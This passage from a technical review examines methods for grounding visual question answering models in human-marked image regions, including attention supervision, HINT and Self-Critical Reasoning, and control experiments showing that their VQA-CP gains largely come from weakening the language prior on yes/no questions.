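Zhang, Niebles and Soto (2018), in *Interpretable Visual Question Answering by Visual Grounding from Attention Supervision Mining*, evaluated both the maps and the answers. They obtained attention cues from Visual Genome, a dataset of photographs in which people had already described and boxed regions for other purposes. For a question such as "What are the people doing?" with the answer "Talking", their program finds the region description that shares the most nouns and verbs with the question and answer, with a minimum of two. It also collects the boxes of individual objects named in the question or answer. This gave cues for about 700,000 of the million Visual Genome questions they used. They also trained on VQA v2 questions, but without cues.

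They used the loss above and gradually lowered $\lambda$ from 1 to 0 to give the model more freedom towards the end of training, because people can disagree about which regions are relevant. They also trained one model with $\lambda$ fixed at 1. The three base models, MCB, MFB and MFH, attend over grid cells.

| Model | Rank correlation with VQA-HAT | Accuracy on VQA v2 |
|---|---|---|
| MCB | 0.276 | 62.27% |
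| MCB, attention loss fading out | 0.517 | 62.24% |
| MCB, attention loss at full strength | 0.580 | 60.51% |
| MFB | 0.276 | 65.22% |
| MFB, attention loss fading out | 0.416 | 65.36% |
| MFH | 0.354 | 66.17% |
| MFH, attention loss fading out | 0.483 | 66.31% |

MCB's correlation with human maps almost doubled, yet its accuracy stayed the same. At full strength, the attention loss brought the correlation close to that between two people, but accuracy fell by 1.76 points. Zhang and colleagues explain that the attention loss dominated the last part of training and interfered with learning the answers. If so, the drop does not show that human-like attention is itself harmful. MFH without any attention loss was about four points more accurate than MCB with much more human-like maps, so model design affected accuracy far more than alignment with human maps did.

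The result for the maps is quite strong, because the cues did not come from VQA-HAT. The models learned to attend to boxes that one group of people had drawn, and their attention became more similar to the regions that another group had sharpened with a mouse for VQA-HAT. It also became more similar to the annotations in VQA-X, where people outlined the evidence for an answer. Some of the improvement could be due to centre bias, though. The centre-only map of Das and colleagues reached 0.458, higher than MFB after training and not far below MFH.

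A later variant, *Interpretable Visual Question Answering via Reasoning Supervision* (2023), supervises attention with written reasoning. The model produces one attention map from the question and another from the correct reasoning, and a loss penalizes differences between the two. The paper reports better accuracy and more interpretable maps.

### Attention priors and predicted gaze

*Guiding Visual Question Answering with Attention Priors* (Le, Le and colleagues, 2023) supplies suitable attention weights without asking people to mark anything, by matching phrases in the question to regions of the image.

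1. A parser extracts noun phrases such as "the wooden cabinets" from the question. A network learns to match their words to image regions by telling the image that belongs to the question apart from images that do not.
2. The matches give each region a prior weight, and the VQA model first learns to reproduce these weights, without seeing any answers.
3. The model then learns to answer. For each question, a gate mixes its own attention weights with the prior ones.

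In the banana example, if the gate gave equal influence to the model's own weights of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1 and the prior weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the mixed weights would be 0.55, 0.35 and 0.1. Unlike in attention alignment, the prior still affects the weights when the model answers new questions.

With this method, UpDn's accuracy rose from 63.3% to 64.3% on VQA v2 and from 61.6% to 63.8% on GQA. A score for how well its most attended region matches the annotated relevant objects in GQA rose from 14.50 to 16.76. BAN, a stronger model, gained only 0.3 points on VQA v2 and 0.2 on GQA. But when BAN had only a tenth of the VQA v2 training data, the priors raised its accuracy from 50.1% to 54.2%. This suggests the priors help most when the model has too few answers to learn from.

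Le and colleagues also replaced the prior weights with ones that contain no information about the question.

| Prior weights given to UpDn | Accuracy on VQA v2 |
|---|---|
| None | 63.3% |
| Random | 63.6% |
| Equal for all regions | 63.7% |
| From a network trained on labelled phrases and objects | 64.0% |
| From the unsupervised matches | 64.3% |

Random weights produced 0.3 points of the one-point gain, so not all of it comes from directing attention to the right objects. The correct matches seem to add only about 0.6 points. A version of UpDn that used the prior weights instead of its own still answered 60.0% of the questions correctly.

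*Multimodal Integration of Human-Like Attention in Visual Question Answering* (Sood, Kögel and colleagues, 2023) adds predicted human attention to the small version of MCAN. One network predicts how much attention people would give each word of the question. Another predicts where they would look in the image during three seconds of viewing, without taking the question into account. The model multiplies these predictions into the attention scores of one text layer and one image layer.

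| Predicted human attention used | Accuracy on VQA v2 test data |
|---|---|
| None | 73.65% |
| Image only | 73.67% |
| Text only | 73.77% |
| Text and image | 73.98% |

After their earlier eye-tracking study, the researchers had suggested making text attention more human-like. When they tried this alone, accuracy rose by 0.12 points. Human-like attention on the image alone made practically no difference, and it lowered validation accuracy by 0.03 points. Using both produced a statistically significant rise in validation accuracy, from 70.06% to 70.28%. The gain was largest for questions of seven words or more, so at least some of it may come from the model processing the question better.

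The image result is weak evidence about attention alignment in general, because a map that does not depend on the question cannot direct the model to the regions relevant to it. In the formula as published, a region's predicted weight also changes how sharply that region distributes its own attention, not how much attention it receives from other regions. Sood and colleagues did not measure whether the model's final attention became more human-like.

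### Attention alignment on VQA-CP

The accuracy figures so far come from in-distribution tests. Selvaraju and colleagues also tested attention alignment on VQA-CP, as a baseline for HINT, their method of training sensitivity. They fine-tuned a trained UpDn model with a loss that penalises differences between how the attention weights and the VQA-HAT maps rank image regions. The maps covered about 6% of the data.

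| Test | UpDn | UpDn with attention alignment |
|---|---|---|
| VQA-CP, all questions | 39.49% | 39.37% |
| VQA-CP, yes/no | 45.21% | 43.02% |
| VQA-CP, number | 11.96% | 11.89% |
| VQA-CP, other | 42.98% | 45.00% |
| VQA v2, all questions | 62.85% | 63.24% |

Attention alignment raised accuracy by 0.39 points on VQA v2 but did not raise it on VQA-CP, where HINT scored 46.73% using the same human maps. Selvaraju and colleagues report, without giving a figure, that alignment brought the model's attention closer to the human maps, but they conclude that it did not reduce the model's reliance on language.

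Accuracy rose by two points on "other" questions, which include those about objects and colours, but fell by about the same amount on yes/no questions, so the overall score does not show either change. In the original VQA experiments, the image had helped most on "other" questions, so alignment may have improved the use of the image there, though accuracy alone cannot show whether it did. Attention alignment gave better results in later experiments in which the relevant object was always among the model's inputs.

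### How later layers can ignore attention

Selvaraju and colleagues attribute the failure to the position of the attention step in the model. Attention weights depend only on earlier layers, so an attention loss does not directly train the later layers that combine the attended features with the question and choose the answer. Those later layers can still rely on the language prior.

For UpDn, this can be written out. Let $s$ be the score of an answer and $g$ the slope of $s$ with respect to the pooled visual feature $\hat{v}$. The effect of a small change in region $i$ is then

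$$\nabla_{v_i} s = \alpha_i \left[\, g + \big(g \cdot (v_i - \hat{v})\big)\, \nabla_{v_i} a_i \right],$$

where $a_i$ is the region's raw attention score. The first term in the brackets is the direct effect of the region's features, and the second arises because changing the region also changes how much attention it receives. Both contain $g$, which depends on the later layers. If $g$ is close to zero, no region has much effect on the answer, however well the attention weights match the human cues.

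Even when $g$ is not zero, it may be too small to overcome the language prior. In the earlier calculation with green bananas, raising the attention on the fruit from 0.9 to 1.0 would still leave "yellow" ahead of "green" by 4.5 to 1.5.

The answer loss trains the later layers, so better attention could help them indirectly. A pooled feature that contains more of the relevant object may be more useful for predicting the answer. But if the question alone already predicts most training answers, the image can't improve the predictions much.

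Selvaraju and colleagues used occlusion to test how far attention reflects what drives an answer. They masked the features of one region at a time, ran the model again and recorded how much the score of its predicted answer changed. They ranked the regions by this change and compared the ranking with those from attention weights and gradients. The rank correlation was 0.10 for attention and 0.48 for gradients.

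These figures support the decision to train sensitivity instead, but 0.48 is only a moderate correlation. The comparison also favors gradients, because gradients and occlusion both measure changes in the answer's score. Attention can affect the answer despite its low correlation, since Chen and colleagues lowered UpDn's accuracy by replacing its attention weights with random ones. A rank correlation counts every region equally, so disagreement among many unimportant regions can hide agreement about the few that matter.

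A more direct test of alignment would be to run the occlusion check on the same model before and after training its attention, to see whether the regions people marked affect the answer more after training. None of these experiments reports that comparison. They show that training can make attention maps much more human-like, but the changes in accuracy are too small and inconsistent to show whether the answers depend more on the marked regions.

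### Rewarding attention in large vision-language models

More recent work has tried something similar with models that write out their reasoning before they answer. *More Thought, Less Accuracy?* (2025) reports that rewarding such a model during training for paying more attention to the image brought little or no gain and made performance on some tasks noticeably worse. The paper suggests that attention does not directly show whether the model uses visual features well, and that more of it is not always better. However, the experiment rewarded total attention to the image rather than attention to the relevant regions.

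Even attention to the right place is often not enough for a correct answer. *Mind's Eye* (2026) examined 200 visual puzzles in which models chose among several pictures, and found a correlation of 0.34 between attention to the correct picture and accuracy. When the models chose wrongly, they attended about as much to the correct picture as to the one they chose.

Conversely, a model can attend less to the image when it answers because it has already put the visual information into words. *Seeing Right, Writing Wrong* (2026) tested three open models, including Qwen3-VL-8B, on spatial questions. Blocking the text's access to the image changed 38–50% of answers when the models answered directly, but at most 0.2% when their complete written reasoning was in context. Attention to the image at the answer fell by 35–46% with the reasoning and by 27–33% with filler text in its place. Much of the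 fall therefore seems to come from having more text to attend to, and the paper concludes that a drop in attention alone is not evidence that a model has stopped using the image.

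## Training answer sensitivity on human-marked regions

Attention alignment does not ensure that the layers after the attention step use the regions people marked. Human Importance-aware Network Tuning (HINT), which Selvaraju and colleagues proposed in 2019, uses the same human maps but instead trains the correct answer's sensitivity to image regions. This sensitivity also depends on those later layers.

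### How HINT works

HINT takes a trained UpDn model and fine-tunes it on questions that have a human attention map.

1. It converts the human map into a score for each region. For the box around region $r$, let $E_{\text{in}}$ be the average value of the map inside the box and $E_{\text{out}}$ the average outside it. The human score is $h_r = E_{\text{in}} / (E_{\text{in}} + E_{\text{out}})$. A score of 0.5 means that the map is equally strong inside and outside the box, and 0.9 means that it is nine times as strong inside.
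2. It computes the sensitivity $S_r$ of the correct answer to each region, by adding up the slopes of that answer's score with respect to the region's features.
3. It goes through all pairs of regions and collects the misranked ones, where the human scores and the sensitivities disagree about which region matters more.
4. It adds up the absolute differences in sensitivity over the set $M$ of misranked pairs, and combines the sum with the ordinary answer loss:

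$$L = \sum_{(r,\,r') \in M} |S_r - S_{r'}| + \lambda L_{\text{answer}}.$$

Here $\lambda$ is the weight of the answer loss, which Selvaraju and colleagues set to 10. They compare only the order of the regions because human scores lie between 0 and 1, while a sensitivity can be any number. They also use the correct answer even when the model scores another one higher, because it is hard to define the evidence for a wrong answer.

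Take the bananas again, with three regions.

| Region | Human score | Sensitivity of "yellow" |
|---|---|---|
| Bananas | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Market stall | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Shop sign | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The human scores and the sensitivities both rank the bananas and the stall above the sign. They disagree only on the order of the bananas and the stall, so the difference between those two sensitivities, $|0.2 - 0.6| = 0.4$, is the whole ranking loss. Training raises the sensitivity to the bananas and lowers the sensitivity to the stall until their order matches the human scores.

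The ranking loss does not measure how much the image affects the answer overall. If all three sensitivities shrank to a hundredth of their size, the loss would fall from 0.4 to 0.004, even though the order would still be wrong. A model that ignored the image would have zero sensitivity everywhere and therefore no ranking loss. Only the answer loss discourages this, and only to the extent that the image helps predict the training answers.

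Ranking the regions correctly is not enough either. The model in the earlier calculation, which answered "yellow" for green bananas, had a sensitivity of 0.45 to the bananas and 0.05 to the stall. On a photograph of ripe bananas, that model would have no misranked pair for HINT to correct.

### Why HINT needs second-order gradients

Training a network involves computing the slope of the loss with respect to each weight and adjusting the weights to reduce the loss. The sensitivities in HINT's loss are already slopes, of the answer's score with respect to a region's features, so training with HINT requires the slope of a slope, or second-order gradient.

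For example, suppose a single number $v$ describes a region in a very small network. An early layer multiplies $v$ by $a$, and a later layer multiplies the result by $b$. The answer's score is $abv$, and its sensitivity to the region is $ab$. The derivative of this sensitivity is $b$ with respect to $a$ and $a$ with respect to $b$, so a loss on the sensitivity generally changes both weights. An attention loss would not include $b$.

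In principle, this answers the objection to attention alignment, but it does not guarantee that training changes the later layers as intended, because many combinations of weights produce the same order of sensitivities.

### HINT's accuracy on VQA-CP and VQA v2

The human maps came from VQA-HAT and covered 40,554 questions, about 6% of the data. Selvaraju and colleagues reported these results in 2019 and used the UpDn model for all of them.

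| Questions | VQA-CP, UpDn | VQA-CP, UpDn with HINT | VQA v2, UpDn | VQA v2, UpDn with HINT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 39.49% | 46.73% | 62.85% | 63.38% |
| Yes/no | 45.21% | 67.27% | 80.89% | 81.18% |
| Number | 11.96% | 10.61% | 42.78% | 42.99% |
| Other | 42.98% | 45.88% | 54.44% | 55.56% |

HINT scored 46.73% on VQA-CP. The best of the earlier UpDn-based methods that Selvaraju and colleagues compared it with, which trains the model against a question-only opponent, scored 41.17%. Methods of that kind also tended to lose accuracy on VQA v2, where HINT gained half a point.

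Most of the improvement on VQA-CP came from yes/no questions, where accuracy rose by 22 points. Accuracy rose by about three points on "other" questions and fell slightly on questions about numbers. On "other" questions, training sensitivity scored less than a point higher than attention alignment with the same maps, which had reached 45.00%. This pattern fits poorly with a general improvement in grounding, because counting depends heavily on finding the right objects and did not improve. Yes/no accuracy can rise a great deal just because a model stops favoring the answer that was more common in training.

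The half-point gain on VQA v2 may come partly from further ordinary training. An earlier preprint by Selvaraju and colleagues reported a higher score on VQA-CP, 47.7%, but a fall on VQA v2 from 62.85% to 62.35%. For the VQA v2 result in the final paper, they also applied the answer loss to questions without a human map. Shrestha and colleagues point out that this meant fine-tuning on the entire training set.

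Selvaraju and colleagues also varied the number of human maps. Accuracy on VQA-CP rose steadily as they added more, and maps for only 1.5% of the data were enough for a gain of about five points. In the preprint, they took the steady rise as a sign that more human supervision would help further. But adding a map also means applying the ranking loss to another question, so accuracy would rise in much the same way if the loss helped for a reason unrelated to which regions the maps mark.

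The result depended strongly on $\lambda$. In the preprint, accuracy on VQA-CP was 47.7% with $\lambda = 10$, but 42.0% with 1 and 40.0% with 100. Selvaraju and colleagues seem to have compared these settings on the test questions, because UpDn's score in the comparison (39.48%) is almost the same as its test score. If so, the reported gain is somewhat optimistic, though hardly by enough to explain a gain of seven points.

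### Sensitivity maps and human trust

Besides measuring accuracy, Selvaraju and colleagues checked whether HINT had made the model's sensitivities more like the human maps. For a model trained on VQA v2, the rank correlation between the two rose from −0.007 to 0.18. They acknowledge that HINT trains exactly this ranking, but the test images were new, so the model had learned something general about which regions people mark.

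Even so, 0.18 is a weak correlation, and the model that reached it had gained half a point in accuracy. The model trained on VQA-CP had gained about eight points, but in the preprint its correlation rose only from 0.007 to 0.06, so its sensitivities still had almost nothing in common with the human maps. The two versions of the paper used somewhat different training, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but they give little reason to think that a closer match with the human maps produced the higher accuracy.

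HINT also changed the attention weights slightly, although it does not train them directly. Selvaraju and colleagues found that the overlap between the most attended box and the regions people had outlined in VQA-X rose from 0.57 to 0.63, where 1 is perfect overlap.

Finally, they asked people which model they trusted more. The main study used image captioning rather than VQA. They had applied HINT to a captioning model, with outlines of everyday objects as the human cues, so that the word "clock", for example, should be sensitive to the clock in the image. Participants saw the correct caption, one of its words, and a map from each model showing which regions mattered for that word. They then rated which model seemed more reasonable. The 42 participants gave 1,000 ratings on 200 pairs of maps, preferring the HINT model in 49.9% of cases and the original model in 33.1%.

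The study supports the conclusion that HINT's maps are more plausible, which is narrower than Selvaraju and colleagues' conclusion that HINT helps models look at appropriate regions and makes them more trustworthy. Participants judged maps for words that the researchers had supplied, and could not tell whether the model relied on the highlighted regions when it wrote its own captions. Caption quality hardly changed with HINT, as a standard score rose from 0.90 to 0.92 on one split of the data and fell from 1.06 to 1.04 on another.

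A smaller study used maps of the VQA model's attention weights for 100 questions. Of the responses, 31% favoured the HINT model, 16.5% favoured the original model, and about half favoured neither.

### Wrong answers that depend on the right region

In some of the preprint's examples, HINT shifted the correct answer's sensitivity to the right region, but the model still answered incorrectly. This can happen because HINT trains only the correct answer's sensitivity, so a wrong answer may be equally or more sensitive to the same region.

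Wu and Mooney (2019), in *Self-Critical Reasoning for Robust Visual Question Answering*, set out to correct this. In their main example, a man is eating a banana and the question is "What is the man eating?" UpDn answers "hot dog", which is much more common in the training data. The banana is the most influential region for the answer "banana", as it should be, but it is also the most influential region for "hot dog", so checking only the correct answer's sensitivities would not reveal the problem.

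Self-Critical Reasoning (SCR) starts with a set $I$ of six objects, chosen from the 36 that the detector finds, that people would probably consider influential. It assumes only that at least one of the six matters, and then applies two penalties.

The influence loss requires one object in the set to matter at least as much to the correct answer $a_c$ as every object outside it:

$$L_{\text{infl}} = \min_{i \in I} \sum_{j \notin I} \max\big(S(a_c, v_j) - S(a_c, v_i),\, 0\big).$$

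Each object in the set has a total, which is the sum of the amounts by which outside objects exceed it. Only the smallest total is kept, and its object becomes the key object $k$.

The self-critical loss then looks at the wrong answers that the model currently scores above the correct one, up to five of them. It penalises each wrong answer $a$ for being more sensitive to the key object than the correct answer is:

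$$L_{\text{crit}} = \sum_{a} w(a)\,\big[S(a, v_k) - S(a_c, v_k)\big].$$

The weight $w(a)$ is small when the wrong answer is close in meaning to the correct one, so answering "cattle" instead of "cow" incurs only a small penalty.

With invented numbers for the man and his banana, and only four objects, the calculation looks like this.

| Object | In the influential set | Sensitivity of "banana" | Sensitivity of "hot dog" |
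|---|---|---|---|
| Banana | Yes | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Hand | Yes | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Plate | No | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Shirt | No | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Only the plate has a higher sensitivity than the banana, by 0.1. The plate and the shirt exceed the hand by 0.3 and 0.1, or 0.4 in total. The influence loss is the smaller total, 0.1, which makes the banana the key object. "Hot dog" is more sensitive to the banana than "banana" is, by $0.5 - 0.3 = 0.2$, so the self-critical loss is 0.2 times the weight. HINT would also have required the sensitivities to the hand and the other objects to be in the right order. Wu and Mooney consider that unnecessary, and dropping the requirement lets them use cues that do not rank the objects.

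The self-critical loss is easiest to justify when the answer names an object or a place. A sink is good evidence for a bathroom and should not make "bedroom" more likely. The loss makes less sense for questions about properties, as one of the paper's reviewers objected (NeurIPS, 2019). To answer "What color is the person's shirt?", a model has to look at the shirt whether it is considering red or blue, so there is no obvious reason why a wrong answer should be less sensitive to that region. The reviewer was satisfied with the researchers' reply and raised the paper's score.

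Another reviewer considered it a strong assumption that one prominent object is enough to answer a question. Wu and Mooney acknowledge this limitation for counting questions, which require a model to consider all the relevant objects together.

SCR needs second-order gradients, as HINT does, but they increase training time only modestly. In their reply to the reviewers, published by NeurIPS, the researchers reported about 25 minutes per pass through the data, compared with 20 for UpDn alone.

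### Attention maps, written explanations and object labels as cues

Wu and Mooney built the influential set in three ways. In one, they used VQA-HAT maps to score every detected object by the same ratio as HINT and took the six highest-scoring objects.

They also used written explanations from VQA-X, a dataset that Park, Hendricks and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Multimodal Explanations*. It contains 41,817 short explanations for 32,886 question-answer pairs, about 5% of the VQA-CP data. One person explained the answer "yes" to "Can these people arrest someone?" by writing "Because they are Vancouver police".

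Park and colleagues left out simple questions such as "What is the color of the banana?" because people find it hard to explain how they recognise a colour. They preferred questions that earlier annotators had judged too hard for children under nine. They also included some of the paired images from VQA v2, which can show whether an explanation depends on the image or only on the type of question.

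For some VQA-X questions, Park and colleagues had people outline the objects or areas that best justify the answer. These annotators saw the whole photograph and knew the answer. In the examples the researchers compare, the outlines follow the objects more closely than the VQA-HAT maps do and include less irrelevant background. The outlines cover only validation and test questions, so a researcher who wants training cues from VQA-X has to derive them from the text.

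Wu and Mooney did this by extracting the nouns from each explanation and looking for detected objects with similar names. They measured similarity with word vectors, which are lists of numbers that are close together for words with related meanings. This method is imprecise. In the arrest example, the evidence is a police banner on some motorcycles, and a search for objects with names like "police" could easily miss it.

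The last source needs no additional human work. Wu and Mooney matched nouns from the question and the correct answer to object labels in the same way. For "What color are the bananas?", this selects the boxes the detector labelled as bananas. For the arrest question, it would select the people but nothing related to the police.

### SCR's results

The SCR figures for VQA-CP are averages over three training runs.

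| UpDn trained with | VQA-CP, all | Yes/no | Number | Other | VQA v2, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cues | 39.7% | 42.7% | 11.9% | 46.1% | 63.5% |
| SCR, objects named in question and answer | 48.47% | 70.41% | 10.42% | 47.29% | 62.3% |
| SCR, VQA-HAT attention maps | 49.17% | 71.55% | 10.72% | 47.49% | 62.2% |
| SCR, VQA-X written explanations | 49.45% | 72.36% | 10.93% | 48.02% | 62.2% |

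All three versions scored higher on VQA-CP than HINT. The pattern across question types matched HINT's but was more pronounced. With VQA-X cues, accuracy rose by almost 30 points on yes/no questions and about two points on "other" questions, but fell by one point on questions about numbers.

On VQA v2, every version lost more than a point. Wu and Mooney call these results competitive and say that the self-critical loss at least does not hurt performance when training and test data have the same distribution, but their figures show a small, consistent drop. If SCR had made the model read images better, one would expect accuracy not to fall on VQA v2, since the image is as useful there as on VQA-CP.

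The influence loss produced most of the gain. Used alone with VQA-X cues, it raised accuracy on VQA-CP to 47.8%, and the self-critical loss added 1.7 points. Accuracy changed little over a wide range of weights for the two losses. It also changed little with the size of the influential set, staying between 48.3% and 49.2% for sets of four to ten objects. Wu and Mooney rightly present this as robustness. The small differences between set sizes also suggest that the exact choice of objects may not matter much, because a set of ten must contain more irrelevant objects than a set of four.

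The comparison between sources of cues raises the same doubt. The sets built from questions and answers contained only 57.1% of the objects in the VQA-X sets and 54.3% of those in the VQA-HAT sets, yet with them SCR kept about nine tenths of its gain from human explanations. The automatic and human sets may usually have shared the one object that mattered, which is all SCR requires. The result would fit equally well if the loss worked whichever objects the set contained.

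Wu and Mooney also tested directly for the problem in the hot dog example by counting how often the model gave a wrong answer that was more sensitive to the key object than the correct answer was. This happened on 35.5% of test questions with UpDn. The rate fell to 22.6% with cues from questions and answers, 20.4% with cues from VQA-HAT and 19.6% with cues from VQA-X. A model that makes fewer mistakes will automatically have a lower rate, but accuracy rose by about ten points while the rate fell by up to sixteen, so fewer mistakes probably do not account for the whole drop. The rest of the drop shows that the self-critical loss had the effect it directly trains for, but not that this made the answers more accurate.

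Wu and Mooney used an artificial experiment to illustrate how SCR is supposed to work. They generated points from two overlapping groups that differ only in horizontal position, and made one group much more common in training and the other more common in the test. An ordinary network learned a biased boundary between the groups. When they marked the horizontal coordinate as important and applied SCR, the boundary moved towards the correct place and test accuracy rose. They do not report the effect of marking the vertical coordinate instead, which carries no information about the group.

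### The comparison with wrong regions

Selvaraju and colleagues infer from their results that the network uses the regions people marked, and that HINT produces a model that is "right for the right reasons". SCR outperforms HINT when both use the same human maps, and Wu and Mooney similarly infer from this that penalising wrong answers' sensitivity to the most influential objects is effective.

The inference has a gap, because fine-tuning with either loss shifts the model's sensitivity towards particular regions and also disturbs its fit to the answer frequencies of the training data. On VQA-CP, the disturbance alone could raise accuracy if it weakened the language prior. Comparing the fine-tuned model with the original UpDn cannot separate the two effects, since the original model has undergone neither.

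One way to separate them is to train with the same loss and questions but the wrong regions. In the banana example, inverting the human scores would give the bananas 0.1, the stall 0.5 and the sign 0.9. The sign would then be misranked against both other regions, the ranking loss would be $0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6$, and training would push the model to rely on the sign. If accuracy on VQA-CP rose only with the correct scores, the choice of regions would have to be part of the explanation. If it rose just as much with the inverted scores, the gain could not depend on looking at the bananas.

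Neither paper reports training on regions chosen without regard to relevance. Selvaraju and colleagues come closest with attention alignment, which uses the same human maps to train a different part of the model. That comparison shows that human maps are not sufficient for a large gain, but leaves open whether they are necessary. Their other experiments vary the number of maps, the number of regions and the weight $\lambda$, always with regions that people had marked as relevant. Wu and Mooney vary the source of the cues, but all three sources aim to find relevant objects.

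The three NeurIPS reviewers did not ask for a comparison with wrong regions either, although one asked how objects missing from the influential set affected the loss. Shrestha and colleagues ran that comparison for both methods the following year.

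## Control experiments with irrelevant and random regions

Shrestha and colleagues trained HINT and SCR on regions that people had not marked as relevant. They kept the losses, questions and base model the same and changed only the cues.

### Human, irrelevant and random cues

They started from a UpDn model that had already learned to answer the training questions, and fine-tuned it only on questions with human annotations. For HINT these were the questions with a VQA-HAT attention map, about 9% of the VQA-CP data. For SCR they were the questions with a written explanation from VQA-X. They trained each method with four kinds of cue:

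- human cues, the importance scores $h$ that come from the annotations;
- irrelevant cues, which replace each score with $1 - h$;
- fixed random cues, which give each region a random number between 0 and 1 and keep it throughout training;
- variable random cues, which draw new random numbers in every epoch (one pass through the training questions).

For the photograph of bananas, the cues might look like this.

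| Region | Human | Irrelevant | Variable random, epoch 1 | Variable random, epoch 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bananas | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Market stall | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Shop sign | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

With the variable random cues, HINT pushes the model towards the stall in one epoch and the bananas in the next, so the model can't learn anything lasting about which region matters. In SCR, wrong cues put the wrong objects in the influential set.

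Shrestha and colleagues ran each version five times and averaged the results. "VQA v2" in the table refers to separate models that they trained and tested on VQA v2.

| Method and cues | VQA-CP, training | VQA-CP, test | VQA v2, validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| UpDn, no cues | 84.0% | 40.1% | 64.4% |
| HINT, human | 73.9% | 48.2% | 61.3% |
| HINT, irrelevant | 71.2% | 48.0% | 60.3% |
| HINT, fixed random | 72.0% | 48.1% | 59.5% |
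| HINT, variable random | 71.9% | 48.1% | 59.4% |
| SCR, human | 75.9% | 49.1% | 61.3% |
| SCR, irrelevant | 75.7% | 49.2% | 59.1% |
| SCR, fixed random | 70.0% | 49.1% | 61.4% |
| SCR, variable random | 69.6% | 49.2% | 61.5% |

HINT gained 8.1 points on the VQA-CP test with human cues and about 8 points with each of the other types of cue. SCR gained 9 points with every type. With human cues, both methods scored close to their published results of 46.7% for HINT and 49.5% for SCR, so errors in reimplementing the methods are unlikely to explain these findings.

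The gain on the VQA-CP test came with a drop in accuracy of 8 to 14 points on the training questions and 3 to 5 points on VQA v2.

### Agreement between the versions

Equal scores could still come from different sets of correct answers. Shrestha and colleagues therefore counted how often two versions were both right or both wrong on the same test question. HINT with human cues agreed with the other HINT versions on 89.7–91.9% of questions, and with the original UpDn on 83.6%. For SCR the figures were 89.3–92.0% and 85.6%. They infer that the versions do not work in fundamentally different ways.

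The HINT versions with wrong cues agreed with each other even more often, on 93.9–96.9% of questions, so the human cues did affect which questions the model answered correctly. HINT with human cues and HINT with fixed random cues scored almost the same but differed on 9.1% of questions, so each was right on roughly 4.5% of questions where the other was wrong. That is about 10,000 questions for each version, since the VQA-CP test set has about 220,000 questions according to *Discovering the Unknown Knowns* (2021), a study of VQA training data. Some of the disagreement must be due to chance differences between training runs, but probably no more than about a third, because the two random versions differed on only 3.1% of questions.

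### Forgetting the training prior

Shrestha and colleagues attribute the gain to regularisation, which is anything that stops a model from fitting its training data too closely. They argue that the extra losses weaken the model's language prior, which is misleading on the VQA-CP test.

Their main example is yes/no questions. "No" is the more common answer in the VQA-CP training data, and "yes" is more common in the test data. To illustrate with invented figures for two models that ignore the image, suppose "no" is correct for 80% of the yes/no questions in VQA-CP's training data and 20% in its test data, and for 60% in both on VQA v2.

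| Model | VQA-CP, training | VQA-CP, test | VQA v2, test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "no" | 80% | 20% | 60% |
| Guesses "yes" or "no" evenly | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The second model is 30 points more accurate than the first on the VQA-CP test and less accurate on the other two. On each of the three, the real results changed in the same direction, but by less.

If forgetting is the cause, most of the gain should come from yes/no questions. Weakening the prior on a yes/no question leaves only one other likely answer, while on a question like "What is the man eating?" it leaves hundreds. The results by answer type fit this prediction.

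| Method and cues | All | Yes/no | Number | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UpDn, no cues | 40.1% | 41.1% | 12.0% | 47.2% |
| HINT, human | 48.2% | 65.2% | 13.8% | 47.5% |
| HINT, irrelevant | 48.0% | 67.2% | 13.5% | 47.1% |
| HINT, fixed random | 48.1% | 66.9% | 13.8% | 46.9% |
| SCR, human | 49.1% | 70.3% | 11.5% | 48.0% |
| SCR, irrelevant | 49.2% | 73.4% | 11.5% | 46.4% |
| SCR, fixed random | 49.1% | 74.7% | 12.2% | 45.1% |

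The overall score is an average over all test questions, so the scores by type imply that about 29% of the questions are yes/no, 15% ask for a number and 56% are "other". With human cues, HINT raised yes/no accuracy by 24.1 points, which adds $0.29 \times 24.1 \approx 7.0$ points to the overall score. "Number" questions add about 0.3 points and "other" questions about 0.2. The published figures are slightly inconsistent, because these contributions total 7.5 points and the reported gain is 8.1, but yes/no questions supply at least 85% of the gain on either total.

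"Other" questions make up more than half of the test and contributed almost nothing. Accuracy on questions about numbers stayed below 14%.

Yes/no accuracy of 65–75% does not show that the models got any of these answers from the image, because a model that overcorrects for the prior can score well above 50% without using it. The answer frequencies in VQA-CP's training and test sets are roughly the inverse of each other, so Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020), in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, scored 83% on the yes/no questions with random guesses that favoured whichever answers were rare in training.

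### A regulariser that pushes every answer towards zero

The forgetting explanation also predicts that a loss with no regions in it should work as well as HINT. Shrestha and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning UpDn with

$$L = \mathrm{BCE}(P, A) + \lambda\, \mathrm{BCE}(P, \mathbf{0}),$$

where $P$ is the list of the model's scores for all possible answers, $A$ is the list of correct scores and $\mathbf{0}$ is a list of zeros. BCE is the binary cross-entropy, the usual answer loss for UpDn. For a single answer with score $p$ and target $t$ it is $-t \ln p - (1 - t)\ln(1 - p)$, which is smallest when $p = t$. The first term trains the model to answer correctly. The second penalises it for giving any answer a score above zero, whether or not the answer is right.

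| Questions that receive the extra loss | VQA-CP, training | VQA-CP, test | VQA v2, validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed random 1% | 78.0% | 48.9% | 62.6% |
| A new random 1% in every epoch | 77.6% | 48.5% | 62.6% |
| All | 75.7% | 48.2% | 62.4% |

The regulariser matched HINT and came within a few tenths of a point of SCR without any human annotations, and it reduced accuracy on VQA v2 less. The best version scored 69.8% on yes/no questions, 11.3% on numbers and 47.8% on "other" questions, almost the same pattern as SCR with human cues.

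A penalty on every answer seems to treat all answers alike, so it is not obvious why it should help. Suppose "no" is correct for 90% of the training questions that begin "Is there a" and "yes" for 10%. If an answer is correct a fraction $t$ of the time, the combined loss is smallest when its score is $p = t/(1+\lambda)$. With $\lambda = 1$, the best scores for "no" and "yes" fall from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.45 and 0.05, so "no" still scores higher.

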